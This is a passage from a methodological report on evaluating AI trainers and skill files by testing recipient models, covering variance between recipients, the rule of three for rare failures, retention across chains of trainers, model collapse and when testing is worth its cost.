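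Estimates of the variance between recipients are rarer, but earlier results in this report give a rough idea. Li, Yue and colleagues compared long with short maths solutions on ten students, and the difference had a standard deviation of about 6 points across students. When they compared large with small teachers, it was about 3.4 points. Anthropic's spreadsheet file raised the scores of two OpenAI models by 8.5 and 10 points and lowered a third model's by 8.5, a standard deviation of about 10. These figures all include some chance variation, so the true spread is probably smaller. Even so, the 4 points between recipients in the example looks realistic, and the 1 point between seeds looks optimistic.

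Each repeat of a run should also have the trainer write its output again. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) proves for a simple case, linear regression, that the variance between students grows in proportion to the random variation in the teacher's answers. In the same paper, noisier teachers also made every student less accurate on average. A tester who trains nine students on one batch of data can't measure the variation that comes from the teacher. Miranda and colleagues regenerated the data for each of their three trials.

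Some errors don't shrink with any number of runs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes these errors, which come from fixed choices, from random variation, which averages out. When recipients use skill files, the harness is one such choice. If every recipient runs in Claude Code, a hundred of them will give a precise estimate of the file's effect there, but that estimate may be quite wrong for OpenHands. The remedy is to vary such choices, or at least to report results for each option separately.

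The formula also leaves out the error from the choice of test questions. Adding questions reduces that error but not the variance between recipients. If we tested one student on a million maths questions, we would learn nothing about how a second student would respond. Similarly, *Ask Which, Not How Good* shows that adding questions can't reduce disagreement between judges.

### Failures too rare for the sample

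An average can hide a few recipients that the trainer's output badly damages. If a tester finds none in a random sample of 30, how common could they still be?

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n recipients is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, which for small p is close to 3/n (the rule of three). With 30 recipients the limit is about 10%, so a clean result is still consistent with a failure rate of one in ten. Getting the limit down to 1% takes about 300 recipients.

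Kirouane and Petrocheilos used the rule when none of 1,000 answers from an untrained model contained reasoning in Greek, which puts an upper limit of 0.3% on the rate of such answers. That limit applies only to answers from that model. If thirty recipients answer 1,000 questions each, the sample of recipients is still thirty, and it may provide less evidence than thirty unrelated recipients would if several share a base model.

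The rule also assumes that the test always detects a failure. If the test detects a damaged recipient only half the time, the limit for 30 clean results doubles to about 20%. This matters most for inherited traits, which may appear only with a particular system prompt or kind of question.

When the main concern is rare but serious harm, random sampling is inefficient. Suppose 2% of recipients fail, all of them among the smallest tenth of models. A tester who samples at random needs 149 recipients for a 95% chance of including at least one failure. The failure rate among the smallest tenth is 20%, so a tester who samples only from that group needs 14.

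A search for failures should include the weakest recipients, the strongest, and those that share the trainer's base model. The weakest are a sensible start, since small students had the most trouble with long solutions. But the spreadsheet file that a small Qwen model wrote did the most damage to Gemini, a much stronger model. For hidden traits, recipients that share the trainer's base model are at greatest risk, whatever their size.

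Results from such a search can't be used to estimate how common failures are, because the tester chose these recipients for being likely to fail. It is better to report them separately from the random sample, or to weight each group by its share of the population.

### Chains with several links

A recipient can also become a trainer. For example, one model might write solutions for a second, which then writes lessons for a third. Testing every model at every level quickly becomes impractical. Measuring the loss at one step and multiplying to estimate the loss across the whole chain takes fewer tests, but it assumes that every step loses the same proportion of competence.

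*SKILLADAM* (2026) provides a measure of the loss, the retention ratio:

retention = recipient's score with the file / source model's score with the same file

The researchers developed skill files on GPT-5.5 and gave them unchanged to the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. Averaged over six benchmarks, retention was 81.3%.

If each link keeps 80% of the gain that reaches it, three links keep 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%. A 20-point gain would shrink to 16 points, then 12.8, then 10.2. Small errors in the estimate also compound. If the true figure is between 70% and 90% per link, three links could keep between 34% and 73%.

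However, the 81.3% doesn't belong in this calculation, because it is a ratio of whole scores, not gains. Without skill files, GPT-5.4-mini already scores 78% as high as GPT-5.5 on average, so most of what the recipient seems to retain is ability it already had. The retention ratio can be high even when skill files make the recipient worse. On simulated household tasks, files from a rival method called SkillOpt had a retention ratio of 76.1% but lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score from 73.1 to 66.4.

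The published scores allow a comparison of gains instead:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5's gain | GPT-5.4-mini's gain | Share of gain kept (%) | Published retention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for answers | 9.8 | 3.0 | 31 | 90.2 |
| Questions about document images | 13.5 | 19.8 | 147 | 98.8 |
| Spreadsheets | 39.3 | 28.9 | 74 | 80.1 |
| Household tasks | 6.0 | 9.7 | 162 | 92.4 |
| Advanced mathematics | 30.1 | 18.4 | 61 | 48.9 |
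| Questions about Treasury records | 39.0 | 33.7 | 86 | 77.4 |

The average gain was 23.0 points for GPT-5.5 and 18.9 for GPT-5.4-mini, so the smaller model kept about 82% of it. That this is so close to 81.3% is a coincidence, as the individual benchmarks show. On the search task, the published ratio suggests that the file carried over almost perfectly, yet it helped the smaller model less than a third as much. In two cases, the smaller model gained more than the larger one. (The scores without files came from an earlier study and each test case ran only once, so the smaller differences could be chance.)

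Even with gains, multiplying assumes that each link loses the same share, whichever models it connects. But a loss might happen only once. For example, one recipient may have trouble with the format of the material, while the next has no trouble with the first recipient's rewritten version. It is safer to test models at the end of the chain in three ways: with no training material, with the first trainer's output, and with the output of the last trainer before them. Comparing the last two results shows how much was lost in between.

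In the most extreme chain, each generation of a model learns only from the previous generation's output. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that language models trained this way got steadily worse, losing the rarer parts of the original data first. They called this model collapse.

Rare material is lost first. Suppose a fact appears in one document in a thousand, and each generation trains on 1,000 documents written by the previous one. The chance that none of them contains the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Once a generation misses it, later generations have nowhere to learn it from. An average score may barely change, because common questions don't depend on that fact.

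Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) responded to an earlier version of this research in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They argued that developers don't normally throw away their old data. When they kept the original data and added each generation's output to it, the models did not collapse. In a linear regression version of the problem, error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each replaces the data. If the data accumulates, the newest batch makes up only 1/i of the data in generation i, so the total error is proportional to

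1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

This sum never exceeds about 1.64. After ten generations, the error is 10 times the first generation's with replacement and 1.55 times with accumulation.

These experiments disagree less than their titles suggest, because they test chains with different rules. Keeping original data stops the errors from growing without limit but doesn't guarantee that later generations improve. A reliable check at each link, like the proof checker in VeruSyn, can also keep mistakes out of the next round of training, but it can't add variety that the teacher's output lacks. Testers of a chain of trainers should therefore include rare tasks and not rely on an average over common ones.

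### When testing only the trainer is reasonable

Not every use of a trainer justifies the cost of testing recipients. At the prices Rank and colleagues give, a ten-hour training run on one H100 costs up to about $30. Training nine recipients once with the company's solutions and once with public ones would take 18 runs and cost up to about $540. Side-effect tests, staff time and any fees for the trainer would add to this. Skill files are usually much cheaper to test because they need no training runs, but trials with people can cost far more.

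A test pays for itself when

chance that it prevents a bad decision × loss it prevents > cost of the test

A $540 test with a 5% chance of stopping a harmful release is worth running if that release would cost more than $10,800. These probabilities are guesses, but the calculation is useful because the test often costs far less than the possible loss.

Testing the trainer alone is most useful for rejecting candidates. A model that can't solve any of the problems is very unlikely to write good solutions to them, so there is little reason to train students to confirm it. But in the experiments, strong solvers often fail to teach well.

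A developer who trains only one student and tests it before release also doesn't need a sample of recipients, because that test measures the result that matters. A small team can reasonably try a skill file based on the trainer's score if they will notice a failure quickly and can delete the file.

As a middle option, a tester can examine the trainer's output without training any students. Miranda and colleagues predicted student performance from measures such as the variety of the prompts and the fluency of the responses, and explained 66% of the variation in results they had set aside. But they chose those results at random, so the same ten teachers probably appeared in both the set-aside results and the rest. The figure may be lower for a new teacher, and these measures are better for narrowing the list than for approving a release.

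Past results justify skipping the test only if little has changed. A new version of the trainer or a different harness can change how much competence carries over, and so can a new prompt, as in AgoraBench. Testing recipients matters most when many people will use the trainer's output and its effects are hard to undo. For example, a company can't retrain the models that customers have already built from its data, although it can withdraw a skill file.
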